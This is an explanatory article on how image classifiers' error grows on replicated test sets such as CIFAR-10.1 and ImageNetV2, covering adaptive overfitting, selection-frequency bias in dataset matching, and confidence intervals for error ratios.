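# Error ratios of image classifiers: how much error grows on a new test set and whether model rankings survive

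## Why classifiers are tested a second time

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Its builders start with a formula that has many adjustable numbers and run it on a training set of pictures that people have already labelled. An optimization procedure changes the numbers until the formula's answers agree with the labels. The finished program is called a trained model, or just a model.

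A model's record on its training set is a poor guide to its quality. Modern neural networks usually get every training picture right, and so would a program that had stored the pictures with their labels and could do nothing else. The builders therefore keep back a second collection of labelled pictures, the test set, and run the finished model on those. Test error is the share of test pictures that the model labels wrongly, and accuracy is the rest: a model that gets 9,300 of 10,000 test pictures right has an accuracy of 93% and a test error of 7%. In symbols, for a model $f$ and $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

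$$\text{test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i],$$

where the term after the sum is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

People usually want to know how likely a model is to be wrong about a picture that played no part in building it. Test error estimates that probability, much as a poll estimates a vote. With 10,000 test pictures drawn at random from the same source, the estimate will be within about one percentage point of the true value at least 95% of the time. This calculation is valid only if the model does not depend in any way on which pictures ended up in the test set.

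### How a test set wears out

Collecting and labelling pictures is expensive, so researchers seldom create a new test set for each model. Instead, they publish a dataset with a fixed split into training and test data, called a benchmark, and compare everyone's models on the same test pictures. Hardt and Recht (2021) write in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that a popular test set is often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. They also quote a 1973 warning by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who described repeated refinement against the same test data as a form of "training on the testing data".

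Repeated use can make a test set less reliable even if nobody cheats. Suppose a researcher trains thirty versions of a network, tests them all and publishes the one with the lowest test error. Some of that version's lead is real, and some is luck because it happens to suit these particular pictures. A second researcher starts from the published version, tries thirty changes and again keeps whichever scores best. Nobody has trained on the test pictures, but the scores have let those pictures influence the design. After some years of this, the published error rates may be lower than the same models would achieve on other pictures from the same source. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that hiding the test set does not prevent it, since the scores are enough to make the choice of model depend on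 the test pictures.

Hardt and Recht describe an extreme example of how test scores can be inflated. Suppose 1,000 "models" guess at random on a two-class problem with 10,000 test pictures. About half of them will score slightly above 50% by luck. A majority vote among only those models will score about 57% on the test set but will still be right half the time on any other pictures, so the extra seven points are noise. With $k$ models tried on $n$ pictures, this kind of inflation can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. If the $k$ models are fixed in advance, the largest error in the estimates grows far more slowly, like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.

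Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much a more typical search gains from picking settings on the test data. Hyperparameters are the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as how fast the adjustable numbers may change. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, they trained one network design under thirty different settings and picked the best of the thirty twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test data. They repeated this thirty times for each of eight designs. Picking on the test data raised the average test score by between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points, and in nearly half of the repetitions both methods picked the same settings.

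That gain is very small, but it comes from one modest random search. Results on a famous benchmark reflect a decade of choices by a whole research community, including which designs to publish. An experiment on a single search can't measure the combined effect of those choices. Testing the published models on pictures that nobody used to develop them comes much closer.

### Three benchmarks

Researchers have done this for three of the most heavily used image benchmarks.

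CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The images are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels. Networks train quickly on such small images, so many researchers have tried new designs on CIFAR-10 first. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. Each paper may have involved many more evaluations that were never published.

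ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, mostly from the image-sharing site Flickr. Workers hired through an online labour market sorted them into categories. When researchers report a score "on ImageNet", they nearly always mean the classification task from a 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes, including 118 dog breeds. The winning entry that year, a neural network now known as AlexNet, did much to start the boom in deep learning. The organizers withheld the labels for the competition's test set, but the labels for its 50,000 validation images are public, and most papers report scores on those. For ImageNet, "the original test set" means these validation images.

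MNIST is the oldest and easiest of the three. Its images are greyscale scans of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high school students. Each is 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Hardt and Recht note that a wide range of modern networks misclassify under 0.5% of the test digits. MNIST matters here because its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000. The other 50,000, from the same source, went unused for about twenty-five years.

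### The models meet new pictures

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) ran the first of these tests in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. They made a new test set of about 2,000 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and ran 30 models on it. All 30 were less accurate than on the original test set, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The accuracy of widely used designs fell from about 93% to about 85%. However, the same model ranked first on both test sets, and no model moved by more than four places.

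*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, extended their work of a year earlier to ImageNet. They assembled 10,000 new photographs, now called ImageNetV2, and again every model lost accuracy, 11.8 points on average. The model that led on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new ones. AlexNet was 64th on both. These figures are for the version of ImageNetV2 that the researchers matched most closely to the original. They built two other versions from the same pool of candidates. On the one made up of the pictures that human annotators had accepted most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original images. A different way of choosing correctly labelled pictures could therefore have reversed the finding that every model did worse.

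*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the 50,000 missing MNIST test digits. Error rates were slightly higher on these than on the standard 10,000, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets.

The added errors can come from adaptive overfitting, but they can also come from a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the sources of two datasets, in either the images or their labels. If the people who collect the new images happen to choose slightly harder ones, every model will do worse on them, including a model that no one ever tuned on the old test set. Testing a single model doesn't show how much of its added error comes from each cause. With many models, researchers can look for a pattern, since overfitting should most hurt the models that have had the most tuning, and these will often be the newest and highest-scoring ones. This comparison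 requires a measure of how much worse each model did.

### The error ratio

Accuracy drop, the original accuracy minus the new, is the obvious candidate. The error ratio is another:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error on the new test set}}{\text{error on the original test set}}.$$

One of the models Recht and colleagues tested in 2018 was a 15-layer network of a standard design called VGG. It mislabelled 7.0% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 15.1% of the new ones. Its error ratio, the new error rate divided by the original, is 15.1 / 7.0, or about 2.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the error rate was the same on both sets.

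The drop in accuracy and the error ratio can rank models differently. The VGG network's accuracy fell by 8.1 points, from an original error of 7.0%. The best model in the same study, a Shake-Shake network, lost only 4.1 points, but its error rose from 2.9% to 7.0%, a ratio of 2.4, which is slightly worse than the VGG network's. The drop is more useful to someone who has to fix the mistakes by hand, because it gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred pictures. The ratio is more useful when accuracies are high and close together, where a small drop can hide a large proportional change. In Yadav and Bottou's tests on MNIST, the error of the classic network LeNet-5 rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, which is only about a quarter of a point but nearly a third more mistakes. That ratio is rough, though, because an error of 0.82% on 10,000 digits is only 82 wrong answers.

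### Size, constancy and order

Once every model has an error ratio, we can ask how large the ratios are, whether they are the same for all models, and whether the models rank in the same order on the new test set as on the old. These questions are easy to confuse, but the answer to one often tells us less about the others than it seems to.

Consider three imaginary models with original errors of 4%, 6% and 10%, and three ways in which a new test set might turn out.

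| Model | Original error | New error, case 1 | Ratio | New error, case 2 | Ratio | New error, case 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | 2.0 | 12% | 3.0 | 14% | 3.5 |
| B | 6% | 12% | 2.0 | 15% | 2.5 | 12% | 2.0 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 20% | 2.0 |

In case 1, every error doubles. The ranking stays the same because multiplying all the errors by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Even if every error had grown fivefold, the old scores would still have identified the best model, though they would have been very poor forecasts of the new scores. Accuracy in case 1 drops by 4, 6 and 10 points, because when all errors grow by the same ratio, better models lose fewer points.

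In case 2 the order is still A, B, C, but the ratios run from 2.0 to 3.0, so an unchanged ranking is no evidence that the ratio is constant. Model A has lost much of its advantage, since it made 40% as many mistakes as C on the original test set and makes 60% as many on the new one. In case 3 the ratios differ by more, and B overtakes A.

How much the ratios may differ before two models change places depends on how far apart the models were to begin with. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the original errors, with $e_A$ the smaller, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the ratios. The new errors are $r_A e_A$ and $r_B e_B$, so A stays ahead exactly when

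$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} < \frac{e_B}{e_A}.$$

For models A and B, the right-hand side is 6/4 = 1.5. The left-hand side is 3.0/2.5 = 1.2 in case 2, so A keeps its rank, and 3.5/2.0 = 1.75 in case 3, so A loses it.

The VGG network made 2.4 times as many errors as the Shake-Shake network on the original CIFAR-10 test set. To fall behind VGG on the new test set, Shake-Shake would have needed an error ratio (new error divided by original error) more than 2.4 times as large as VGG's. Its ratio was only about 1.1 times as large. Near the top of the table, a much smaller difference in ratios could change the ranking. Two other models in the 2018 study had original errors of 2.9% and 3.0%. Their ratios were 2.8 and 2.6, so they swapped places, with new errors of 8.1% and 8.0%. That gap is about two images on a test set of about 2,000.

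## Obtaining a comparable new test set

The error ratio changes if the new images are harder or easier to classify than the old ones. New images can come from a held-out part of the original collection, a replication of the original procedure, or another source that covers the same classes. These options differ in how much work they take and in what a ratio above 1 would mean.

### Where the pictures can come from

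A held-back part of the original collection gives the cleanest comparison. Suppose the makers of a benchmark collect 20,000 labelled test images, split them at random, publish one half and keep the other private for ten years. Both halves have the same source and the same labellers, so a model whose designers had used neither half would have the same error rate on both, apart from chance differences. If the published models do clearly worse on the private half, adaptive overfitting is the only remaining explanation.

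Dataset makers almost never hold back extra test data for later use. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST has one only because Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the digits that its makers never distributed.

A replication doesn't have to be planned when the original test set is made. The builder collects pictures from the same source, follows the original instructions and tries to end up with the same mix. But overfitting and harder pictures can then both raise the error ratio. Comparing many models helps to distinguish the two causes, but if years of tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, the result would look just like a harder test set. Recht and colleagues concede that their replications can't exclude this, and that testing for it would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as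 the old one.

In *CIFAR 10.2*, Lu, Nott and colleagues released a second replication of the CIFAR-10 test set, with 2,000 test images and 10,000 training images. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), they used the same source as CIFAR-10.1 but different annotators. Comparing the two replications shows how much the result depends on who selected the images.

Using images from another source usually takes the least work, because someone has often collected them already. *CINIC-10 is not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (2018) describes a dataset of 270,000 images in the CIFAR-10 format, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet images. The paper notes that images from the two sources do not necessarily have the same distribution. The CIFAR-10 images must be removed before the dataset can be used as a new test set, as *Accuracy on the Line* did. That paper also used STL-10, another dataset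 derived from ImageNet, which has a monkey class instead of CIFAR-10's frog class.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues considered using Open Images, a large public dataset, but decided against it because every dataset has its own biases and some things, such as cars and mobile phones, had changed in appearance since the late 2000s. An error ratio from such a set measures how well a model performs on a different kind of photograph, but provides little evidence about whether the old scores were inflated.

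A set like CIFAR-10-C doesn't help with that question either, because its images are existing CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, each applied at five strengths.

### How CIFAR-10.1 was made

The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small colour images. Tiny Images was built by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines and filing the results under each noun, so many of the pictures have little to do with their keyword. For CIFAR-10, paid students went through the keywords that belonged to the ten classes and picked out suitable pictures, and the researchers then checked the students' choices. Every keyword still had unused pictures, which made a replication possible.

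Recht and colleagues first found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image by looking up its exact copy in Tiny Images. The most common keyword among the airplanes is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" is third, so a new set full of ordinary airliners would not have been comparable. They kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, and these 250 keywords cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rare ones because learning them would have improved a model's accuracy very little, and including them might have accidentally made the new set harder.

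Two of the researchers then divided the work as the students and their supervisors had. "Author A" took the students' role and followed the original instruction sheet. For each keyword, Author A first looked at the pictures already in CIFAR-10 and then chose similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, for a total of about 9,000. "Author B" took the supervisors' role and removed every picture that seemed unclear or against the rules. When this left too few pictures for a keyword, Author A chose more. Author A had to examine every available picture only for "alley cat", which accounts for less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10. From the pictures Author B kept, they drew a random sample in which each keyword had the same share as in CIFAR-10.

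The last step was to remove near-duplicates. For each new image, the researchers inspected the ten most similar images, by distance between pixel values. They removed any near-duplicate of another new image or of a CIFAR-10 image, drew a replacement, and repeated the process until they found no more. A near-duplicate of a training image mostly tests memorization, and one of an old test image may bring back the overfitting that the new set is supposed to avoid.

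The researchers ran no classifier on the new images until the set was final, so that the models' predictions could not influence the choice of images.

The check for near-duplicates was stricter for the new test set than for the original, and this affects the error ratio. By the stricter standard, about 800 of the 10,000 original test images, or 8%, are near copies of training images, and most models get 99% to 100% of those right. The 15-layer VGG network has an original error of 7.0%. If it makes no mistakes on the near copies, its error rate on the other 92% of the images is 7.0 / 0.92, or 7.6%. This difference of 0.6 points is small compared with the network's accuracy drop of 8.1 points, but it lowers the error ratio noticeably, from about 2.2 to 15.1 / 7.6, or about 2.0. Since nearly every model gets the near copies right, the correction lowers all the ratios by about 8% and hardly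 affects comparisons between models.

Recht and colleagues give two reasons for collecting only 2,000 images. First, a model that gets 90% of them right has a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%, which was precise enough because they weren't interested in drops as small as one point. Second, some keywords had few good pictures left, so a larger set would have forced Author A to accept more doubtful ones, and the set might have become harder as it grew. The small size is a bigger problem when the goal is a ratio, though. In terms of error, the interval runs from 8.7% to 11.4%, so the ratio's numerator is uncertain by about an eighth in either direction.

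Only 8% of the new images show ships, against 10% in the original test set, because many of the rare keywords that the researchers had left out were for ships. To correct this, they built a second version with exactly 200 images in each class. Weaker models gained about 0.3 points on it, and the best model's drop stayed the same.

### How ImageNetV2 was made

ImageNet was harder to copy. Its training images came from several search engines, while its validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. Recht and colleagues chose to replicate the validation set partly because of this single source.

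The researchers searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, using pictures from July 11, 2012 to July 11, 2013, the year after the final data release for the 2012 competition. Searching the years in which ImageNet's makers had collected would have avoided any change in what people photograph, but the makers might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years, and the rest might include near copies that are hard to spot. For classes that ran short, the researchers extended the search to July 2014, and they also tried other search words, including translations.

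They sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" order. Flickr may have computed relevance with a model trained on ImageNet, and the top results would then have favoured pictures that such models classify easily. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Most of these pictures were unusable, so the researchers hired workers to check them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online labour market that ImageNet's makers had used. Each task showed a worker 48 pictures and the definition of a class, and the worker ticked every picture that contained the object. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it.

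Each grid also contained at least six original validation images, half of them from the class in question. This let the researchers measure how often their own workers selected the original images. They needed that measurement because the ImageNet publications don't give the share of votes an image needed to be included in each class. Even with those thresholds, the researchers couldn't have rehired the 2010 to 2012 workers in 2018, and new workers might judge differently.

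They then matched the selection frequencies separately for each class, because the classes differ greatly. Workers ticked pictures of African elephants 80% to 100% of the time, but they often confused the class "nail", meaning the fastener, with fingernails. For each class, the researchers sorted the annotated validation images by selection frequency into five equal-width bins from 0 to 1, then drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's validation images lay between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that bin. When a bin was empty, they took an image from the next higher one, which made the set slightly easier but affected only 0.8% of the images.

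Finding near-duplicates took more work than on CIFAR-10. Because the search results were sorted by date, a single event could fill a class with pictures of one scene, as the 2012 Olympics did for the gymnastics horizontal bar. The researchers computed each candidate's 30 nearest neighbours under three similarity measures and reviewed the closest pairs by eye.

Finally, they looked through the whole set themselves, with original validation images beside the new ones, and replaced pictures that were wrong, blurred or unlike the originals. In one version, about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues. ImageNet has fewer of those, so they replaced some of them with live sharks. They made 33 passes before they had nothing left to change.

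Such decisions are subjective, so the researchers checked whether the reviewing had made the test set harder. They had saved every version, and after settling on the last one they ran a ResNet, a standard neural network, on all of them. The reviewing had raised the ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so it can't have caused the drop. Still, this subjective step changed accuracy by a third of the average drop that they went on to report.

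### Three samples from one pool

The rule for choosing among correctly labelled candidates mattered even more. The three versions of ImageNetV2 come from the same pool, and Recht and colleagues reviewed all of them for wrong labels. The table gives the average change in top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct label. The last column converts that change into an error ratio for a model with an original error of 24%.

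| Sample | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) | Error ratio at 24% original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread over the five bins as the validation images | 0.73 | -11.8 | 1.49 |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | -3.2 | 1.13 |
| TopImages | The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 | 0.91 |

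The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 14 points, roughly the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. Changing one rule for building the test set can thus move every score by as much as several years of progress in network design did. The range could have been wider, since the researchers calculate that they could have drawn a test set from the pool on which the models did even worse. Its images would have had correct labels, and on average more than half of the workers would have ticked them.

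A published error ratio for "a new ImageNet test set" therefore means little without the selection rule. All three rules are defensible, but MatchedFrequency has the best claim to be a replication because its average selection frequency, 0.73, is close to the 0.71 that the same workers gave the original validation images. If anything, the new images looked slightly easier, which made the 11.8-point drop more puzzling.

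### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this claim. With only ten workers per picture, the measured selection frequency is a rough estimate of the true one, which is the share of workers who would select the picture if a very large number were asked. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but these errors don't cancel out once somebody uses the estimates to decide which pictures to keep.

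The researchers explain this with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. To find pile B coins that match pile A, a person flips every coin ten times and keeps the pile B coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this. The chosen coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but when the person flips them again, about half will land tails. Studying the first ten flips could not have revealed this difference, because the person used those flips to choose the coins.

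The Flickr candidates correspond to pile B. Most of them were poor pictures of their class, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. Suppose a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both get 8 ticks out of 10. The Flickr picture comes from a pool in which low frequencies are common, so it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance, and its true frequency is probably lower than the ImageNet picture's. A new test set built by matching many such pairs will look comparable to ImageNet but contain harder pictures.

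Engstrom and colleagues also work out the size of the effect in a simple model. Let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency. In the raw pool, $s$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the target, meaning the original test set, it follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$, which leans towards higher values. Each picture gets $n$ annotators, and the builder accepts raw pictures at the rates needed to make the measured frequencies match. The true frequencies in the new set then have the distribution

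$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{target} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{raw pool}.$$

The second term arises because the builder does not know $s$ exactly. With exact knowledge, the right policy would be to accept each picture with probability proportional to $s$. The builder sees only the number of ticks, $k$, and the acceptance rate that matches the measured frequencies is proportional to $k+\alpha$. A picture with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ ticks on average, so its average chance of acceptance is proportional to $ns+\alpha$. The $ns$ term favours good pictures, as it should, but $\alpha$ is the same for every picture, so it lets in an unfiltered sample of the raw pool.

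With ten annotators and $\alpha=\beta=2$, the raw pool's share is 4/14, or 29%. The true average frequency is 0.60 in the target and 0.50 in the pool, so it is about 0.57 in the new set, although the builder's records would show 0.60. Adding annotators reduces the pool's share slowly. It is still 9% with 40 annotators, and getting it below 1% would take about 400. These parameters are only an illustration, since real frequencies don't follow this distribution exactly, but the error has the same direction whenever the pool is worse than the target and the measurement is noisy.

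### Measuring the frequencies again

Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequencies again to expose images that had scored high by chance. They had 40 new workers look at each ImageNetV2 image and each image in a sample of the original validation set, mixed together in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. ImageNetV2 had appeared to be 2 points higher before the new measurement, but was now 4.5 points lower.

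Both averages are far above the earlier 71% and 73%, so the two crowds clearly worked differently. Engstrom and colleagues paid more, admitted only workers with a good record, shuffled the pictures and put more good pictures into each grid. These changes seem unlikely to have produced the deficit, because the workers could not know which dataset a picture came from.

A reanalysis of the first crowd's answers supports the same conclusion. The researchers repeated the matching with only five of the ten answers for each picture and kept the others for checking. The resulting set's average frequency was 0.71 by the answers used for matching, the same as ImageNet's, but 0.69 by the other answers.

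Two further tests on the old answers support the explanation. Before any matching, models were 20.8 points less accurate on the Flickr pool than on ImageNet. Matching with five answers per picture cut the gap to 14.0 points, and matching with ten cut it to 12.2, with no sign of levelling off. In the second test, the researchers discarded the worst candidates before matching, using answers that they did not reuse. Accuracy on the resulting set was about 3 points higher, though its measured selection frequency was almost the same. If the matching had worked as intended, the quality of the starting pool would have made no difference.

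The deficit is 2 points in the old answers and 4.5 points in the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the difference between the averages is a poor measure of the effect on accuracy. For example, if half of the workers had ticked nothing, the difference would halve, but the pictures would be just as hard.

### How much of the drop remains

To correct the scores, one has to estimate how accurate a model would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original set. Write $a(s)$ for the model's accuracy on new images with true frequency $s$, and $p_1(s)$ for the distribution of true frequencies among the original images. The adjusted accuracy is

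$$\int_0^1 a(s)\,p_1(s)\,ds.$$

In effect, the calculation gives more weight to kinds of image that are too rare in the new test set and less to kinds that are too common. Nobody can observe $s$ directly, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the integral in three ways. For the models they tested, the uncorrected drop averaged 11.7 points.

The simplest estimate uses the measured frequencies from the 40 workers in place of the true ones. This alone reduces the drop to 5.7 points. The estimate still matches on a noisy measurement, so it probably corrects too little.

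They next applied the jackknife, a standard statistical technique for removing such errors. It repeats the calculation with one worker's answers left out each time, then uses the change in the result to project what an unlimited number of workers would give. This reduces the drop to 4.6 points. The projection assumes that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The data depart slightly from this assumption, in a way that suggests the jackknife also corrects too little.

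The last method models the noise explicitly. The researchers modeled the true frequencies in each dataset as a mixture of three beta distributions, assumed that each worker ticks an image with probability $s$, and chose the mixture that best fit the observed ticks. They then fitted a smooth curve for $a(s)$ and computed the integral. The remaining drop was 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. It hardly changed when they used fewer than half of the workers or a mixture with more than four times as many parameters.

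For a model with 24% original error, the uncorrected accuracy drop of 11.7 points means a new error of 35.7% and a ratio of 1.49. The corrected drop of 3.6 points means a new error of 27.6% and a ratio of 1.15, with a range of about 1.09 to 1.21. Before the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the original images was associated with 1.13 extra points on the new ones. After it, the figure is 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so better models no longer clearly lose fewer points.

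The case for a large correction is strong. The simplest calculation, which needs new annotations but no assumption about the shape of any curve, removes about 6 of the 8.1 points. The exact figure of 3.6 is less secure because it depends on the fitted model, and it may be too high for two reasons. Workers differ in how readily they tick images, which adds noise that the model ignores. Also, two groups of workers have approved the original images, one hired by ImageNet's makers and one in 2018, while only the later group has approved the new images. Neither effect is easy to measure with the existing data. The correction also doesn't show how much of the remaining drop is due to overfitting and how much to some other difference between the images.

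Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), who include the four builders of ImageNetV2, found in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that trained people were equally accurate on the original and the new images, while every model did worse on the new ones. This doesn't contradict the correction for selection frequency, which concerns why the new images are harder for models. But even if selection frequency fully explained the drop, models would still have a weakness that trained people lack. Someone who cares about that weakness can reasonably quote the uncorrected ratio, since it describes errors on real, correctly labelled photographs. The corrected ratio estimates how much error would have grown on a better-matched set that nobody has collected, and it is the one to use when asking whether the old scores were inflated.

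### What to record and what to hold back

Anyone building a new test set should keep every annotator's answer for every picture, including rejected pictures, rather than only an average per picture. Engstrom and colleagues could reanalyse the first crowd's work only because the individual answers still existed. Those records also showed that 5.6% of the answers came from a worker who had judged the same picture more than once, so ten answers carry slightly less information than ten independent ones would.

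The selection rule needs the same care. Because ImageNet's thresholds were missing, its replicators had to invent a matching procedure, which turned out to be the weak point. Recht and colleagues recommend publishing the code that builds a dataset, because a paper can't list all the choices involved. For a replication, this means publishing the search terms, dates and sort order, the bins, the test for near-duplicates and every intermediate version. They also suggest giving all annotators a common set of pictures to label, so that later builders can compare their annotators with the earlier ones.

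The builder should hold back some of the annotators' answers when choosing the pictures. If each picture has twenty answers, the builder can match on ten and check the match with the other ten, which will reveal any shortfall before any model is run. Starting with a better pool also helps, because the pictures that get through because of noise will be less bad. A first group of annotators can remove the hopeless candidates, and a second group can supply the answers for matching. The two groups' answers must stay separate, or the selection will again depend on scores that are high by chance.

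A new test set starts to become less reliable as soon as researchers can see their scores on it. Recht and colleagues propose that makers of future benchmarks keep an additional test set hidden for several years. This set should be chosen at random from the finished images, after the final review and before anyone runs a model.

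## Computing an error ratio and its uncertainty

An error ratio is one error rate divided by another. It is useful only if both rates describe the same model and we know how much they could have varied by chance.

### Scoring the models

Before running any model on the new images, the analyst fixes the list of models, their trained weights and the preprocessing (everything done to an image before it reaches the network, such as resizing and cropping). Changing any of these after seeing the new scores would amount to tuning on the new test set. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues used published code for every deep network. They also took VGG and ResNet networks from two sources each, in case one source's code had a quirk. The two VGG networks had similar error ratios, 2.3 and 2.2.

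The same program should then score both test sets, even though a score on the original set has usually been published already. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues wrote their own version of Fisher vectors, a method that predates modern neural networks. Its top-5 accuracy on the original set, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, was 17 points below the published figure. The error of their strongest version rose from 44.3% on the original set to 57.4% on the new one, a ratio of 1.3. Dividing by the published error of about 27% would have given a ratio of 2.1, and most of the apparent growth would have come from the difference between the two programs.

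The program should save each model's answer for each image, not just the totals. The totals are enough to compute one ratio, but comparing two ratios or correcting wrong labels later requires the individual answers.

### An interval for one ratio

Write $e_1$ for a model's error on the $n_1$ original images, $e_2$ for its error on the $n_2$ new ones, and $r = e_2/e_1$ for the ratio. Medical statisticians use the same quantity under the name "risk ratio", for example to compare death rates in two groups of patients. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, describe a simple approximate interval for it, the Katz log interval. Its standard error is

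$$\text{SE}(\ln r) = \sqrt{\frac{1-e_1}{n_1 e_1} + \frac{1-e_2}{n_2 e_2}},$$

and the 95% interval runs from $r/m$ to $r \times m$, where $m = \exp(1.96 \times \text{SE})$.

The formula follows from the variance of an error rate, which is $e(1-e)/n$. A small change in $e$ changes $\ln e$ by about $1/e$ times as much, so the variance of $\ln e$ is about $e(1-e)/n$ divided by $e^2$, or $(1-e)/(ne)$. The two test sets contain different images, so the variances of their log error rates add. The logarithm is convenient because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, and on the log scale a doubling and a halving are equally far from no change.

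The best model in the 2018 study was the Shake-Shake network trained with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture. Its error was 2.9% on the original test set and 7.0% on the new one, or about 290 mistakes on 10,000 images and 141 on 2,021. The two terms under the square root are 0.0033 and 0.0066, so the standard error is 0.100 and $m$ is 1.22. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2.41 by 1.22 gives an interval of about 2.0 to 2.9.

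The table adds DARC, a network trained with an extra penalty meant to reduce overfitting, and a version of AlexNet built for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Original error | New error | Ratio | SE of ln r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 | 0.100 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| DARC | 3.4% | 10.5% | 3.1 | 0.084 | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| AlexNet | 18.0% | 31.1% | 1.7 | 0.039 | 1.6 to 1.9 |

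Recht and colleagues report an interval for each error rate but none for the ratios. Dividing the lowest new error by the highest original error, and the highest new error by the lowest original error, gives too wide a range for the ratio, because the two error rates would have to be at opposite extremes of their intervals at once. For Shake-Shake, this range is 1.9 to 3.2.

When a model makes very few mistakes, the Koopman score interval is a better method, though it takes a computer to solve. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each kind of interval would contain the true ratio. In small samples, the Katz interval was usually wider than necessary, and the Koopman interval almost always came closer to the intended 95%. The choice hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where the Koopman interval for Shake-Shake is also 2.0 to 2.9. But the Katz interval can't be calculated if a model makes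 no mistakes on one of the sets. The Koopman interval still can, though it has no upper limit if the original error is zero.

These intervals cover only random variation in which images ended up in each set. They leave out any systematic difference in how people chose the images, and any adaptive overfitting that made the original error too low. They also apply to only one trained network, and training the same design again from a different random start would give a somewhat different network with a different ratio. Anyone comparing two designs should therefore train each several times, and *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends using the same set of random starts for both.

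### How many new images a ratio needs

When errors are rare, $1-e$ is close to 1 and the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of mistakes on the original and new sets. Precision therefore depends on how many mistakes a model makes, and better models make fewer. AlexNet's ratio rests on 1,800 old mistakes and about 630 new ones, Shake-Shake's on 290 and 141. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2019 study by Recht and colleagues had errors of 1.6% and 4.5%. Its ratio is 2.8, but the interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.6. The models that people most want to know about have the least certain ratios.

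To plan a new test set, choose how far the upper end of the interval may lie above the ratio, as a fraction $d$, guess the new error from a small pilot sample, and solve the formula for $n_2$:

$$n_2 = \frac{(1-e_2)/e_2}{\left(\ln(1+d)/1.96\right)^2 - (1-e_1)/(n_1 e_1)}.$$

| Upper end above the ratio by | AlexNet | DARC | Shake-Shake with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 270 images | 1,500 | 2,500 |
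| 15% | 480 | 3,800 | 7,700 |
| 10% | 1,200 | impossible | impossible |

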